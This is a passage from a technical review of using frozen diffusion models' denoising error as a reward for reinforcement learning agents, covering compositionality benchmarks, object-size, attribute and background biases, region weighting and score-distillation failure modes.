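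Computation is another obstacle. Tang and colleagues report about 3.9 seconds per denoising step for a 49-frame video with the large Wan model on an H200, a high-end data-centre GPU. If one step covers both predictions, scoring a window for each of two million training frames would take 90 days on one such GPU. Using windows that don't overlap would reduce this to about 44 hours, but each frame would get only one score.

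Nobody appears to have published a TADPoLe-style reward that uses a flow-matching video model. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards an agent using generated videos of the task. On a pick-and-place task, the agent scored 796 with the normal generated videos and 574 with videos that contained physical errors, such as teleporting objects. With the benchmark's dense reward alone, it scored 454. A video model with flawed physics can therefore still provide a useful reward, at least when the reward comes from generated videos rather than denoising error.

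## Objects, attributes and relations: what the score can tell apart

A prompt for a robot arm often names a relation between objects, such as "the mug next to the coffee machine". The mug and the machine are both visible before and after the arm moves the mug, so a reward that depends only on which objects are present scores the two frames about the same. Any remaining difference could be misleading. For example, if the arm briefly hides the mug, the score may drop, and the policy could learn to keep the arm out of the way instead of moving the mug.

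The relevant ability is compositionality, which means responding to how the words of a caption combine and not just to which words it contains. In most tests of it, a diffusion model picks the right caption for one image. That is easier for these models than ranking images, which is the task when the score is used as a reward.

### Two images and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 examples, each with two photos and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that only detects mugs and grass can't match each caption to its photo.

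The model scores all four combinations of photo and caption. Suppose that it gives these invented scores, where higher means a better match:

| Caption | Photo of a mug in grass | Photo of grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| "there is a mug in some grass" | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| "there is some grass in a mug" | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Thrush and colleagues compute three results for each example:

- The text score is 1 if the right caption wins for both photos. Here it does (0.30 beats 0.25, and 0.50 beats 0.45).
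- The image score is 1 if the right photo wins for both captions. Here it is 0, because the mug in grass loses in the first row (0.30 against 0.45).
- The group score is 1 only if the text and image scores are both 1, so here it is 0.

Random scores would pass the text test 25% of the time, because two comparisons must both be correct, and the same is true of the image test. The group test requires the two correct combinations to have the two highest of the four scores. Six pairs are equally likely to have the highest scores, so the chance of passing is 16.7%. Crowd workers reached 89.5% on the text test, 88.5% on the image test and 85.5% on the group test.

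A reward corresponds to a single row of the table. The model's scores in the example do reflect the relation, because each photo scores higher with its own caption than with the other. But the second photo scores higher than the first with either caption, so a policy rewarded for "there is a mug in some grass" would learn to put grass in the mug.

Real models often prefer the same photo whichever caption they are given. A model that always does this gets an image score of 0%, so a score well below 25% suggests such a preference. Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had an image score below 25%. CLIP's was 10.5%, although its text score was 30.75%. On a small subset where both photos came from the same series, usually with the same people and a similar background, CLIP's image score was 0%, while human raters scored 91.3%. Frames from one simulator are at least as similar to each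 other as these photos are.

### Early results with diffusion models

In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had a higher text score than two large CLIP models. The results, in percent, depend on which words the captions swap:

| Words swapped | Examples | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 141 | 27.0 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
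| Relations | 233 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Both | 26 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 80.8 |
| All | 400 | 28.2 | 33.0 | 38.5 |

The labels describe the words that are swapped. The mug and grass example counts as an object swap, even though the picture changes in a spatial relation. "A person sits and a dog stands", paired with "a person stands and a dog sits", counts as a relation swap.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so Li and colleagues attribute its lead to a better connection between the words and the image. The lead is small for relation swaps. The model's text score of 29.2% means it got 68 of 233 examples right, and guessing would get about 58, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so this is weak evidence that it does better than chance. Its largest lead, in the "both" row, comes from 26 examples, many with very short captions such as "fire truck" and "truck fire".

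Winoground also tests more than composition. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 examples and concluded that only 171 test composition directly. Others depend on a small or blurred detail, an odd picture or knowledge of French. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites their finding that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores relations, and a lead of a few points over CLIP could come from something else, such as recognising unusual objects.

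Two other benchmarks, CLEVR and ARO, isolate composition better. CLEVR pairs computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes with captions such as "a large sphere and a small cylinder" and the same caption with the sizes swapped. Krojer and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 67.9% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 59.5% for CLIP, compared with 50% for guessing. Clark and Jaini also found that, on synthetic scenes, diffusion models could match some attributes to the right objects while CLIP could not.

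ARO swaps words in the captions of real photos, for example turning "the man is wearing the shirt" into "the shirt is wearing the man". Krojer and colleagues' diffusion classifier scored 50.0% on relations, the same as guessing. Two other ARO tasks scramble the word order of captions. The classifier scored 23.5% and 33.2% on these, compared with 52.0% and 58.8% for CLIP and 20% for guessing.

The denoising error may miss relations that other scores from the same network can detect. Kong and colleagues' 69.1% on relation captions, for example, came from the alignment term. Discffusion, which scores captions by the network's attention to the image, reached 85% on one of the word-order tasks with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 32% for the denoising error. Tests of the plain error could therefore underestimate TADPoLe, although these results are for choosing a caption rather than rewarding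 an agent.

The results are much worse when the task is to choose an image for a caption. Krojer and colleagues got a Winoground image score of 0.25% with the raw denoising error, which is one example out of 400. The same photo nearly always had the lower error under both captions. Subtracting the error without text raised the image score to 10.2%, still well below chance and slightly below the 13.8% of their CLIP baseline. TADPoLe's reconstruction term probably has the same problem.

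The same method does much better when the two images show different things. On a set of photo pairs, it chose the right photo 86.2% of the time when the object differed, 80.5% when the subject differed and 77.3% when the verb differed. This is the most direct comparison of objects and actions in the form that a reward needs, and it suggests that the method detects actions, though less well than objects. But the wrong photo may also differ in many other ways, so the test is far easier than Winoground's.

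Further training helped only a little. Krojer and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 109,000 captioned photos and penalised it for denoising well with wrong captions or wrong photos. The Winoground image score rose from 10.2% to 12.3%, and accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 50.0% to 52.3%. In a comparison using only ten noise draws, training with wrong photos raised accuracy at finding the right Flickr photo from 46.1% to 52.9%, but training with wrong captions raised it only to 47.0%. Choosing captions and choosing images seem to be partly separate skills, even within one network.

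### Three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten benchmarks

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. It compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 medium with five CLIP models on ten benchmarks, divided into 33 tasks. For the diffusion models, it uses the plain denoising error, averaged over 30 noise levels. Every task is to choose a caption, and where a benchmark has paired images, the paper uses the text score.

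Averaged by category, the CLIP models did better on recognising objects and on counting, and about as well on the harder attribute tasks. Stable Diffusion 3 medium led on position. These are some of the individual results, in percent, with the best of the five CLIP models in each row:

| Task | Guessing | Best CLIP | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position: VisMin | 25 | 9 | 19 | 13 | 44 |
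| Position: SPEC | 25 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 43 |
| Position: What'sUp A | 25 | 34 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Position: What'sUp B | 25 | 31 | 27 | 28 | 37 |
| Position: CLEVR | 50 | 54 | 49 | 51 | 59 |
| Colour binding: CLEVR | 50 | 53 | 63 | 81 | 57 |
| Objects: SugarCrepe | 50 | 92 | 85 | 87 | 72 |
| Counting: VisMin | 25 | 65 | 36 | 39 | 26 |

Only version 3 medium has the lead on position. Versions 1.5 and 2.0 score close to chance on four of the five position tasks and below chance on the fifth. This is a problem for TADPoLe, which uses version 2.1 for still images and builds its video reward on 1.5. Version 2.1 wasn't in the comparison, but it is closely related to 2.0. There is therefore little reason to expect the plain denoising error to reflect "left of" or "on top of" with the published models. Even version 3 medium is often wrong, and on What'sUp A it does no better than the older versions.

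Attributes show almost the reverse pattern. In CLEVR's colour task, the wrong caption swaps the colours but names the same objects and colours as the right one, and version 2.0 still chose correctly 81% of the time. So the error can depend on more than which words the caption contains. A reward for "the red block" in a scene with a red and a blue block may be more realistic than one for "the block behind the bowl".

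Version 3 medium is the best of the three at generating complex scenes, but its overall accuracy was 39%, compared with 43% for the earlier versions. FLUX, another strong image generator, did no better than version 3 medium on any of 14 position tasks. A builder therefore can't choose a reward model by how well it generates images.

There is little newer evidence. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) still used Stable Diffusion 2, which attached attributes to the wrong object less often than OpenCLIP did. Image quality has improved, but *CoBind* (2026) reports that text-to-image models still make systematic errors when a prompt combines several objects, attributes and relations.

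### Images that the model drew itself

Version 3 medium may have done poorly because the benchmark photos look unlike the images it generates, which tend to be glossy, with large, well-centred objects. Jeong and colleagues tested this explanation with Self-Bench, a benchmark made of generated images. Each of the three versions generated four images for every prompt in an existing collection, which covers single objects, two objects, colours, colours assigned to two objects, counting and position. Three people checked the images, and an image counted as correct only if all three approved it.

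For a prompt such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", the classifier had to choose between "left of", "right of", "above" and "below". The table gives its percentage accuracy on the correct position images, where guessing would give 25%.

| Scored by | Images by SD 1.5 (6) | Images by SD 2.0 (19) | Images by SD 3 medium (113) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 67 | 26 | 30 |
| SD 2.0 | 67 | 84 | 34 |
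| SD 3 medium | 33 | 42 | 89 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 33 | 37 | 33 |

The numbers in brackets are how many of each model's 400 position images people accepted. Six and 19 images are too few for precise percentages, but the last column, with 113, is more reliable. Three people agreed that each of those images showed the stated relation, and version 2.0 chose the right preposition for only a third of them. A separate run in the paper gives 47% for this combination, still far below the 89% that version 3 medium reached on its own images.

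When the models classified their own images, those that generated more accurately also classified more accurately, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two accuracies. Jeong and colleagues conclude that a diffusion model can classify what it can generate, provided that the images come from its own domain. Differences in task difficulty probably explain part of the correlation, because a single object is easier to generate and to recognise than a spatial relation.

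The classifier may also detect something other than the visible relation. Version 3 medium picked the original prompt for 72% of its 400 position images, including the 287 that people had rejected. Since the figure for accepted images was 89%, the figure for rejected ones must be about 65%. Some of the rejected images may have shown the right relation and failed for another reason, such as a half-missing object. But OpenCLIP picked the original prompt for only 36% of the 400. The prompt may leave traces in a generated image that help the same model denoise it, even when the objects are in the wrong places. If so, accuracy on a model's own images overstates how well it detects relations.

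Version 3 medium lost accuracy on other models' images, even on simple tasks. When it had to identify two objects, its accuracy fell from 98% on its own images to about 60% on images from the other two versions. Version 2.0's accuracy on the same task fell from 98% to about 89%. The newer model is apparently more sensitive to the domain gap, even though all of these images look like ordinary Stable Diffusion output to a person.

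Image size also affects accuracy. Version 3 medium identified the correct position in 94% of its own images at full resolution but only 71% after they were shrunk, with 100 noise levels in both cases. At least for this model, rendering small frames to save computation could remove much of the ability to distinguish positions, which a relational reward needs.

### Finding the noise levels that matter

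The domain gap affects some noise levels much more than others. On some tasks with images from version 2.0, version 3 medium had zero accuracy at more than half of the noise levels, so an average over all levels includes many that select the wrong caption. In the reverse test, version 2.0 had no noise levels with zero accuracy.

Jeong and colleagues therefore learned how much each noise level should count. For each image and caption, they computed the error at 100 noise levels and kept these errors fixed. They then fitted weights that made the right captions most probable, using 5% of a benchmark's labelled data and another 5% for validation. To avoid overfitting, they made the weight depend on the noise level through a cubic function, which has four adjustable numbers.

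With these weights, version 3 medium's accuracy on CLEVR's colour binding rose from 63% to 98%. (The 57% in the earlier table came from 30 noise levels.) Its accuracy on What'sUp A rose from 30% to 42%. The errors evidently contained the information, but equal weighting had obscured it. The older versions gained much less. Version 2.0 improved by 8 points on colour binding, 4 on What'sUp A and 2 on CLEVR's position task, so new weights are unlikely to make TADPoLe's current models sensitive to position.

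A more dramatic result, on Self-Bench's position task, deserves less trust. Learned weights raised version 3 medium's accuracy on the other models' images from 33% to 95%. Jeong and colleagues fitted these weights to all the data as an upper bound, with a separate weight for each noise level. The other two versions had together produced only 25 correct position images. If the fit used those 25 images, 100 adjustable weights could match almost any set of answers.

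Methods without labels did not give the same benefit. Using only the noisier half of the timestep range left version 3 medium at 59% on colour binding and 31% on What'sUp A. In another run, Clark and Jaini's exp(−7t) weighting raised the model's accuracy on colour binding from 60% to 75% but lowered it on CLEVR's position task from 62% to 51%. Teaching the model a word for the benchmark's visual style and adding "in the style of" that word to each caption raised accuracy on What'sUp A from 26.5% to 29.3% but lowered it on colour binding from 59.1% to 57.1%.

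The best noise levels for relations may also lie above the range of 400 to 500 that TADPoLe uses for poses. According to *CoBind*, a generator must establish spatial relations before the layout becomes fixed, while the image is still very noisy. Fathi and colleagues used only levels 800 to 999 for their attribute tests. But little of the frame survives at those levels, so there may be only a narrow range, or none, where the model's prediction of the layout is still uncertain but the layout can still be recovered from the noisy frame.

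### What to expect on simulator frames

CLEVR is a better guide than Self-Bench to the accuracy to expect on the simulator's frames. Like those frames, CLEVR images show rendered objects on a plain background, whereas the high accuracies on Self-Bench were measured on images that text-to-image models generated. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 59% on position in CLEVR with equal weights.

A builder can estimate the domain gap before training. Jeong and colleagues measured the distance between the average CLIP vectors of 50 benchmark images and 50 images generated from the benchmark's captions. For version 3 medium, learned weights tended to help more when this distance was larger, adding 4 or 5 points on the four closest datasets and 12 to 35 points on the three most distant, which included both CLEVR tasks. Seven datasets are too few to establish a rule, but a large distance is a good reason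 to distrust equal weighting and noise levels copied from elsewhere.

Labels for learning new weights are easy to produce in a simulator, because the builder can place the mug and write the matching caption. But using them weakens the zero-shot claim, and a builder who knows where the mug is could reward its position directly. Learned weights would be worthwhile if the builder could fit them on a few relations and reuse them for many others, but Jeong and colleagues fitted them separately for each task. They also fitted the weights for choosing captions. A reward has to rank frames, so its weights should be fitted for that instead.

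The builder can easily set up a Winoground-style test for this by rendering a mug on a box and a box on a mug, then scoring both frames with both captions, using the same noise. The image score shows whether the reward would rank the frames correctly. "Next to" needs a different test because it is symmetric, so "the machine next to the mug" describes the same frame as "the mug next to the machine". For this relation, the builder can keep the caption fixed, move the mug away in steps, and check that the reward falls.

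If the text score is good but the image score is poor, the builder might improve the reward by comparing the error under the prompt with the error under the opposite caption, rather than the error under no prompt. In the invented Winoground table, subtracting the second row from the first gives 0.05 for the mug in grass and −0.05 for the grass in a mug, so the right photo now gets the higher reward. This works whenever the text score is 1, because the subtraction removes any advantage a photo has regardless of the caption. It needs no more runs of the network than TADPoLe does.

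None of these papers tests such a reward in training. It measures only which of two captions fits a frame better, so a frame that shows neither relation could still score well. It also can't help where the model fails to choose the right caption, as versions 1.5 and 2.0 mostly do for position.

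## Size, word order and background as shortcuts

Even if a diffusion model can distinguish a pressed button from an unpressed one, the difference may be too small to affect the reward. Luo and colleagues average both of TADPoLe's terms over the whole latent, so each part of the frame counts in proportion to its area. If an object covers a share f of the latent, either term equals

f·(average over the object) + (1 − f)·(average over everything else)

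A small change across most of the scene can therefore outweigh a large change in the object that the prompt is about.

### A small button in a large frame

Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a 512×512-pixel frame into a 64×64 latent with 4,096 cells. A button 24 pixels square covers 9 of them. Suppose pressing the button changes a term by 0.1 in each of those 9 cells. The average over all cells would then move by 9 × 0.1 / 4,096, or about 0.0002. A change of only 0.001 in every cell would move it almost five times as much.

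A local change of 0.1 is also a generous assumption, because the alignment term in the earlier invented frame was only 0.0004. If pressing the button instead raised the alignment term tenfold in the button's cells, from 0.0004 to 0.004, the average would rise by 2% and the reward by about 0.009. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, it would take over 2,000 draws for each frame before the difference between their mean rewards reached two standard errors.

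This problem arises when words in the prompt change the prediction over a large area. A large background doesn't cause it if the prompt leaves the prediction there unchanged, because both terms are then zero in that region.

Small objects are also harder for the network to represent. According to *SOEDiff* (2024), a 64×64-pixel area of a 512-pixel image shrinks to a single cell in the middle of the network. The button would fill about a seventh of that cell. Training may make this worse. In *TOGBench*, Jeong, You and Kim (2026) studied a generator of aerial images in which the objects covered about 1.5% of the latent. The denoising error was higher on the objects than on the background at every noise level, but the objects received only about 1.5% of the weight in the training loss.

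### Attributes on the wrong object

In July 2026, Fathi and colleagues published ASOB-Bench, which tests diffusion classifiers for errors in attribute binding, size-order and background. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which has the same text encoder, so differences in the two models' results can't come from how they encode the caption.

The attribute test uses pictures of two objects, such as a strawberry and a banana. The correct caption is "a red strawberry and another object". A model misbinds the colour if it prefers "a yellow strawberry", since the yellow belongs to the banana. The paper summarises the errors with a score called CAB, for concept association bias:

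CAB = (misbound − correct + 1) / 2

where both quantities are fractions of the answers. A score of 0.5 means that the two outcomes are equally common, and higher scores mean more misbinding. The other figures in the table are percentages.

| Attribute | OpenCLIP correct | OpenCLIP misbound | OpenCLIP CAB | Diffusion correct | Diffusion misbound | Diffusion CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 11.2 | 86.7 | 0.88 | 21.2 | 64.0 | 0.71 |
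| Unnatural colour | 61.9 | 36.1 | 0.37 | 61.5 | 33.9 | 0.36 |
| Part of an object | 9.5 | 60.2 | 0.75 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 0.52 |
| Material or texture | 25.9 | 44.5 | 0.59 | 7.9 | 15.6 | 0.54 |
| Shape | 38.2 | 61.9 | 0.62 | 55.4 | 44.6 | 0.45 |
| Size | 33.8 | 66.2 | 0.66 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 0.47 |
| Temperature | 25.8 | 74.2 | 0.74 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 0.51 |

Diffusion has the lower CAB in every row, but this overstates its advantage. In Fathi and colleagues' table, diffusion got 7.9% right on two-object material and texture and OpenCLIP got 25.9%, which contradicts their statement that diffusion also had higher two-object accuracy in every category they added. Diffusion's CAB is low there because it seldom chose either object's material. It was also worse than OpenCLIP at naming the material of a single object (36.6% against 64.4%).

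For shape, size and temperature, the correct and misbound answers add up to about 100%, so guessing would give 50%, and diffusion's accuracy is within six points of that on all three. OpenCLIP is systematically wrong on these attributes and diffusion is not, but a reward this close to chance would still be mostly noise.

Fathi and colleagues ran one denoising step, decoded the result and mapped where it differed from the original picture. In a scene with an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, the error was mostly on the eggplant, although every caption described the carrot. When they used unnatural colours instead, the error moved to the carrot. Their explanation is that "carrot" already implies orange, so the largest remaining mismatch is on the other object. The caption "a purple carrot" can then get a low error because "purple" helps the model denoise the eggplant.

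They also fully denoised a picture of a table and a round clock with the caption "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. This didn't happen when the caption left out the word "square".

With natural colours, the error fell mostly on the wrong object at noise levels of 600 and above, and most strongly around 800. TADPoLe uses noise levels of 400 to 500 for poses, so misplaced attributes may be less of a problem there.

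### Large objects and word order

The size-order test uses scenes of two to five objects, one of them noticeably larger than the rest. The model chooses between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. In the easy version, the correct caption names the large object first, and the wrong caption changes that object. In the hard version, the correct caption names the large object last, and the wrong caption changes a smaller one.

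| Model | Easy version | Hard version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.3% | 58.5% | 36.8 points |
| OpenCLIP | 99.7% | 76.8% | 22.9 points |

Diffusion did only slightly better than chance (50%) in the hard version. Fathi and colleagues attribute this to summing the error over the image. In one of their heatmaps, the error is highest on the small object that the caption got wrong, but a large fork adds enough error to hide the difference.

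This explanation is incomplete. Both captions name the fork, so if they are scored with the same noise, most of the fork's error should cancel when the classifier compares them. Size can affect the choice only if the changed word also alters the prediction on the fork. Clark and Jaini's tests of Google's Imagen show how this could happen. Imagen often gave a small object the colour of a larger one. For instance, it chose "a gray sphere" when the sphere was yellow and the larger object was grey. They suggest that at high noise levels, knowing the colour of a large region helps denoising even if the caption attaches that colour to the wrong shape.

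Word order seems to matter less than size. For correct captions, the large object's share of the error was nearly the same whether the caption named it first or last. But the two versions of the test change size and order together, so comparing their accuracies can't separate the two effects. Scoring the same image against captions that name the same objects in different orders would isolate the effect of word order.

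Placing the adjective next to its noun seems to help. Fathi and colleagues tried 12 phrasings on part of the natural-colour set. Those that began "a purple carrot", or the equivalent for another fruit, had lower CAB scores (0.61 to 0.69) than the three that put the colour after the noun or in a separate clause (0.73 to 0.82). "A red button" is therefore probably a safer prompt than "a button coloured red".

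### Background

For the background test, Fathi and colleagues used 20 classes from ImageNet-B, an existing dataset in which other researchers had already altered the backgrounds of photos. They added only the version with no background, by cutting out the object. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| generated from the class name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
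| generated from a caption of the photo | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

The diffusion model's accuracy fell by 15 points with conflicting colours and 19 with conflicting textures. The paper gives OpenCLIP's loss as about 2 points, but the table shows 5.5 and 7.4, which are still much smaller losses than diffusion's. The clearest comparison comes from removing the background, which lowered diffusion's accuracy by 10 points and barely changed OpenCLIP's. Part of diffusion's original accuracy evidently came from the background, although a cut-out object may also look unfamiliar to the model.

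The heatmaps are weaker evidence because a detailed background is hard to denoise under any caption. They show more error on the background than on the object, even in unaltered photos. A map of the difference between two captions' errors would show which regions determine the answer.

Fathi and colleagues repeated some of the tests with Stable Diffusion 3. As in the earlier tests, accuracy fell, from 75.6% to 48.2% between the two size-order versions and from 42.1% to 26.7% with conflicting textures. But this model did so badly on unaltered photos that the size of these drops isn't very informative.

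Other work seems to contradict this. Wang and Chen describe diffusion classifiers as inherently robust to misleading correlations. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, with most waterbirds on water. On the worst combination of bird and background, a diffusion classifier was 79.4% accurate, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. They argue that a model that must account for the whole image has to keep learning after it has learned the background.

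That result may not apply to TADPoLe, because Li, Kumar and Pathak trained their models from scratch on labelled pictures from each dataset. A text-to-image model learns from web captions, which tie objects to their usual surroundings. When *Balancing Act* (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion for a crow and a duck, without naming a background, it mostly drew the crow on land and the duck on water. The prompt "a dog walking" may similarly change the model's prediction for the grass as well as the dog.

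### Shape and texture

Diffusion classifiers favor shape over texture, which probably helps with poses. Clark and Jaini tested pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Imagen classified 84.4% of them by shape, Stable Diffusion 72.5%, and CLIP 51.6%.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these answers, 93% of Stable Diffusion's matched the shape, close to the human average of 96%. For CLIP, the figure was 80% with one prompt and 57% with an ensemble of 80 prompts. For ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, it was only 21%.

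The noise may explain much of this preference for shape, since it hides fine texture before outlines. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, its preference for shape rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy on a wider set of distorted images fell from 56% to 43%.

A simulated humanoid has roughly the outline of a person but not the skin or clothes, so a score that depends on shape should transfer to it better than one that depends on texture. This may help explain why TADPoLe works on poses, though kneeling and squatting are harder to tell apart than a cat and an elephant. The diffusion models were much worse than people at recognising rotated images, and had trouble drawing upside-down ones. A handstand may therefore be a harder prompt than kneeling, even though its outline is just as distinctive.

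### Predictions for trained agents

These studies all test caption selection for existing pictures, so the behaviours below are predictions of what a policy might learn if the same biases affect its reward.

| Bias | Predicted behaviour | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Small objects count for little | The arm reaches a typical pushing pose and leaves the button unpressed | Score the button pressed and unpressed with the arm fixed, then repeat with the camera closer |
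| Attributes on the wrong object | For "pushing a red button", the arm keeps another red object in clear view | Recolour the other object; the reward should stay the same |
| Large objects dominate | The agent moves closer to a fixed camera to fill more of the frame | Score one pose at several distances |
| Word order | Reordering the prompt changes which part of the task the agent learns | Score the same clips with both orders and compare the margins |
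| Background | The agent moves or falls so that more of a fitting background is visible | Put the same poses on several backgrounds; their ranking should not change |
| Shape over texture | The agent finds a pose with the right outline but the wrong depth or facing | Score pairs with matching outlines, such as front and back views |

The background can act as a shortcut when the agent can change how much of it is visible, such as by covering a patch of grass, revealing more of it or walking to a different part of the scene. A fixed patch that is visible in every frame adds about the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't favour any action. To test for a background shortcut, a builder can render the agent separately and paste it onto other scenes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does much the same with photos to train classifiers.

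TADPoLe also makes it easy to see which parts of the frame its reward comes from. Both terms have a value for each latent cell before averaging, and plotting these values takes no extra runs of the network. If most of the alignment term for "pushing a button" comes from the tabletop, there is little reason to start training on this reward.

### Weighting the error by region

An obvious remedy is to give the relevant region more weight. Several image generators already do this in training. *Text2Traffic* (2025) increases the weight of edited regions because a large unchanged background otherwise overwhelms the training signal from small objects such as traffic cones. *DC-ControlNet* (2025) weights each foreground cell by the total area divided by the foreground area. If this weight is W and the object covers a share f of the latent, the object's share of the total weight is

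W·f / (W·f + 1 − f)

For the 24-pixel button, W is 455, and the button's share rises from 0.2% to about 50%.

Using only the button's cells would make the button's effect on the average 455 times larger. Averaging over fewer cells would also make the score noisier. If the noise is independent from cell to cell, it would grow by a factor of about 21, so the signal-to-noise ratio would still improve about 21-fold.

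The weights require a mask of the object. *DiFiC* (2024), a method for grouping similar images, takes one from the diffusion model's attention maps and computes the error only on the main object. Such masks may be too coarse for a button. *SeeDiff* (2025) found that a 16×16 attention map highlights only a few parts of an object and lacks sharp boundaries. Each cell of such a map covers 32×32 pixels of a 512-pixel frame. Attention can also select the wrong object. Fathi and colleagues found that, for "a purple carrot", the attention for "carrot" moved to the eggplant in the image.

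A simulator can usually supply an exact mask, because it tracks which object it drew at each pixel. The builder then has to name the relevant object, which is extra information but much less than a hand-written reward needs. The code also needs a rule for frames where the arm hides the button. If those frames score zero, the policy may avoid reaching for the button, and if they keep the last visible score, it may learn to hide the button when the score is high.

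Cropping is simpler than masking. Enlarging a 128-pixel square around the button to 512 pixels makes the button 96 pixels wide, so it covers 144 latent cells instead of 9. Rendering the close-up with a second camera avoids the blur caused by enlargement. But a tight crop can cut off the robot arm, and the image may then no longer fit a prompt that mentions it. Nobody appears to have tested masks or crops in a TADPoLe-style reward.

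## What goes wrong when a diffusion model's score is optimised

Since 2022, researchers have used frozen diffusion models to optimise images, 3D objects and animations, and the results include blurred surfaces, garish colours and animals with several faces. Training a policy on TADPoLe's reward also optimises such a model's score, so some of these failures should carry over to trained agents. Others can't, because the policy can change only how a simulated body moves.

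### Deriving score distillation

For score distillation sampling (SDS), Poole and colleagues took the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model and used it to adjust the image instead of the network. Let θ be the parameters of a 3D scene and x the image that a renderer draws from it. With z = a·x + b·e0 as before, the loss is

L = E[w(t)·‖ec − e0‖²]

The true noise e0 doesn't depend on the scene, so the chain rule gives

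∇L = E[2a·w(t)·(ec − e0)·(∂ec/∂z)·(∂x/∂θ)]

The factor ∂ec/∂z is the network's Jacobian, which describes how each entry of the prediction responds to each entry of the noisy image. The factor ∂x/∂θ describes how the pixels respond to the scene's parameters. Poole and colleagues dropped the network's Jacobian and absorbed 2a into the weight, which leaves the SDS update:

E[w(t)·(ec − e0)·(∂x/∂θ)]

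Each step subtracts a small multiple of this from θ.

Poole and colleagues first tried the full gradient, but it didn't produce realistic images, even when they optimised pixels directly instead of a 3D scene. The Jacobian also takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise levels. Another team got the full loss to work with carefully chosen noise schedules, but Poole and colleagues found it brittle.

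Poole and colleagues show that, without the Jacobian, the update is the gradient of a weighted Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than of the denoising error. Here, the divergence measures how far the distribution of noisy versions of the rendered image is from the model's distribution of noisy images for the prompt.

In practice, SDS uses the guided prediction in place of ec. With guidance scale s, the bracket (ec − e0) becomes

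(eu − e0) + s·(ec − eu)

The first part moves the render towards images to which the model assigns high probability, whatever the prompt. The −e0 term in it averages to zero over many draws, so it doesn't change the average direction, but it cancels much of the randomness in eu. The second part moves the render towards images for which the implicit classifier gives the caption a higher probability. Poole and colleagues set s to about 100, far above the values people use to generate images, so the second part dominates.

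In *Adversarial Score Distillation*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out that guidance breaks the derivation above, because the original loss doesn't use the guided prediction. They instead derive the update from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator. In their account, SDS uses a fixed and poorly chosen discriminator.

### Too smooth or too vivid

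Wei and colleagues used SDS to optimise a 2D image of an astronaut riding a horse. The image was over-smooth at a guidance scale of 7.5 and over-saturated at a scale of 100. Using only the second part of the SDS update, which is nearly the same as using a huge guidance scale, over-saturated both 2D images and 3D objects.

The toy case from "Turning the denoising error into a reward" shows why high guidance exaggerates. There, a frame is a single number x, which averages 0 without the prompt and 2 with it. Averaged over the noise, the first part of the update is 0.5·x and the second is s·(0.3·x − 1.6). They cancel at

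x = 1.6·s / (0.5 + 0.3·s)

| Guidance scale s | Where the optimisation settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 7.5 | 4.36 |
| 100 | 5.25 |
| second part only | 5.33 |

Frames that fit the prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 in x, so a scale of 100 gives a result 6.5 standard deviations above their average. If x measured colour vividness, the result would be over-saturated.

The toy case doesn't explain the blur at low guidance, since it settles exactly at the average fitting frame when s = 1. *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM* (Lukoianov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde et al., 2024) attributes the blur to the random noise in SDS. After a change of variables, the updates in SDS and DDIM, a standard method for generating images, differ essentially only in their choice of noise. Each DDIM step reuses the noise predicted at the step before, so successive steps move towards the same picture. SDS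 draws new noise every time, so each step may move towards a slightly different picture, and the result is a blurry compromise. High guidance reduces the variation between those pictures but produces the vivid colours.

*Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking*, by Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues (2025), identifies a different problem. On two-dimensional toy data with a known distribution, SDS settled where there was hardly any data. One possible cause is that SDS follows the density of noisy images, in which nearby peaks merge. Suppose a frame is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. Once the noise has a standard deviation above 1, in the frame's units, the blurred density has a single peak at 0, a value the frame never takes.

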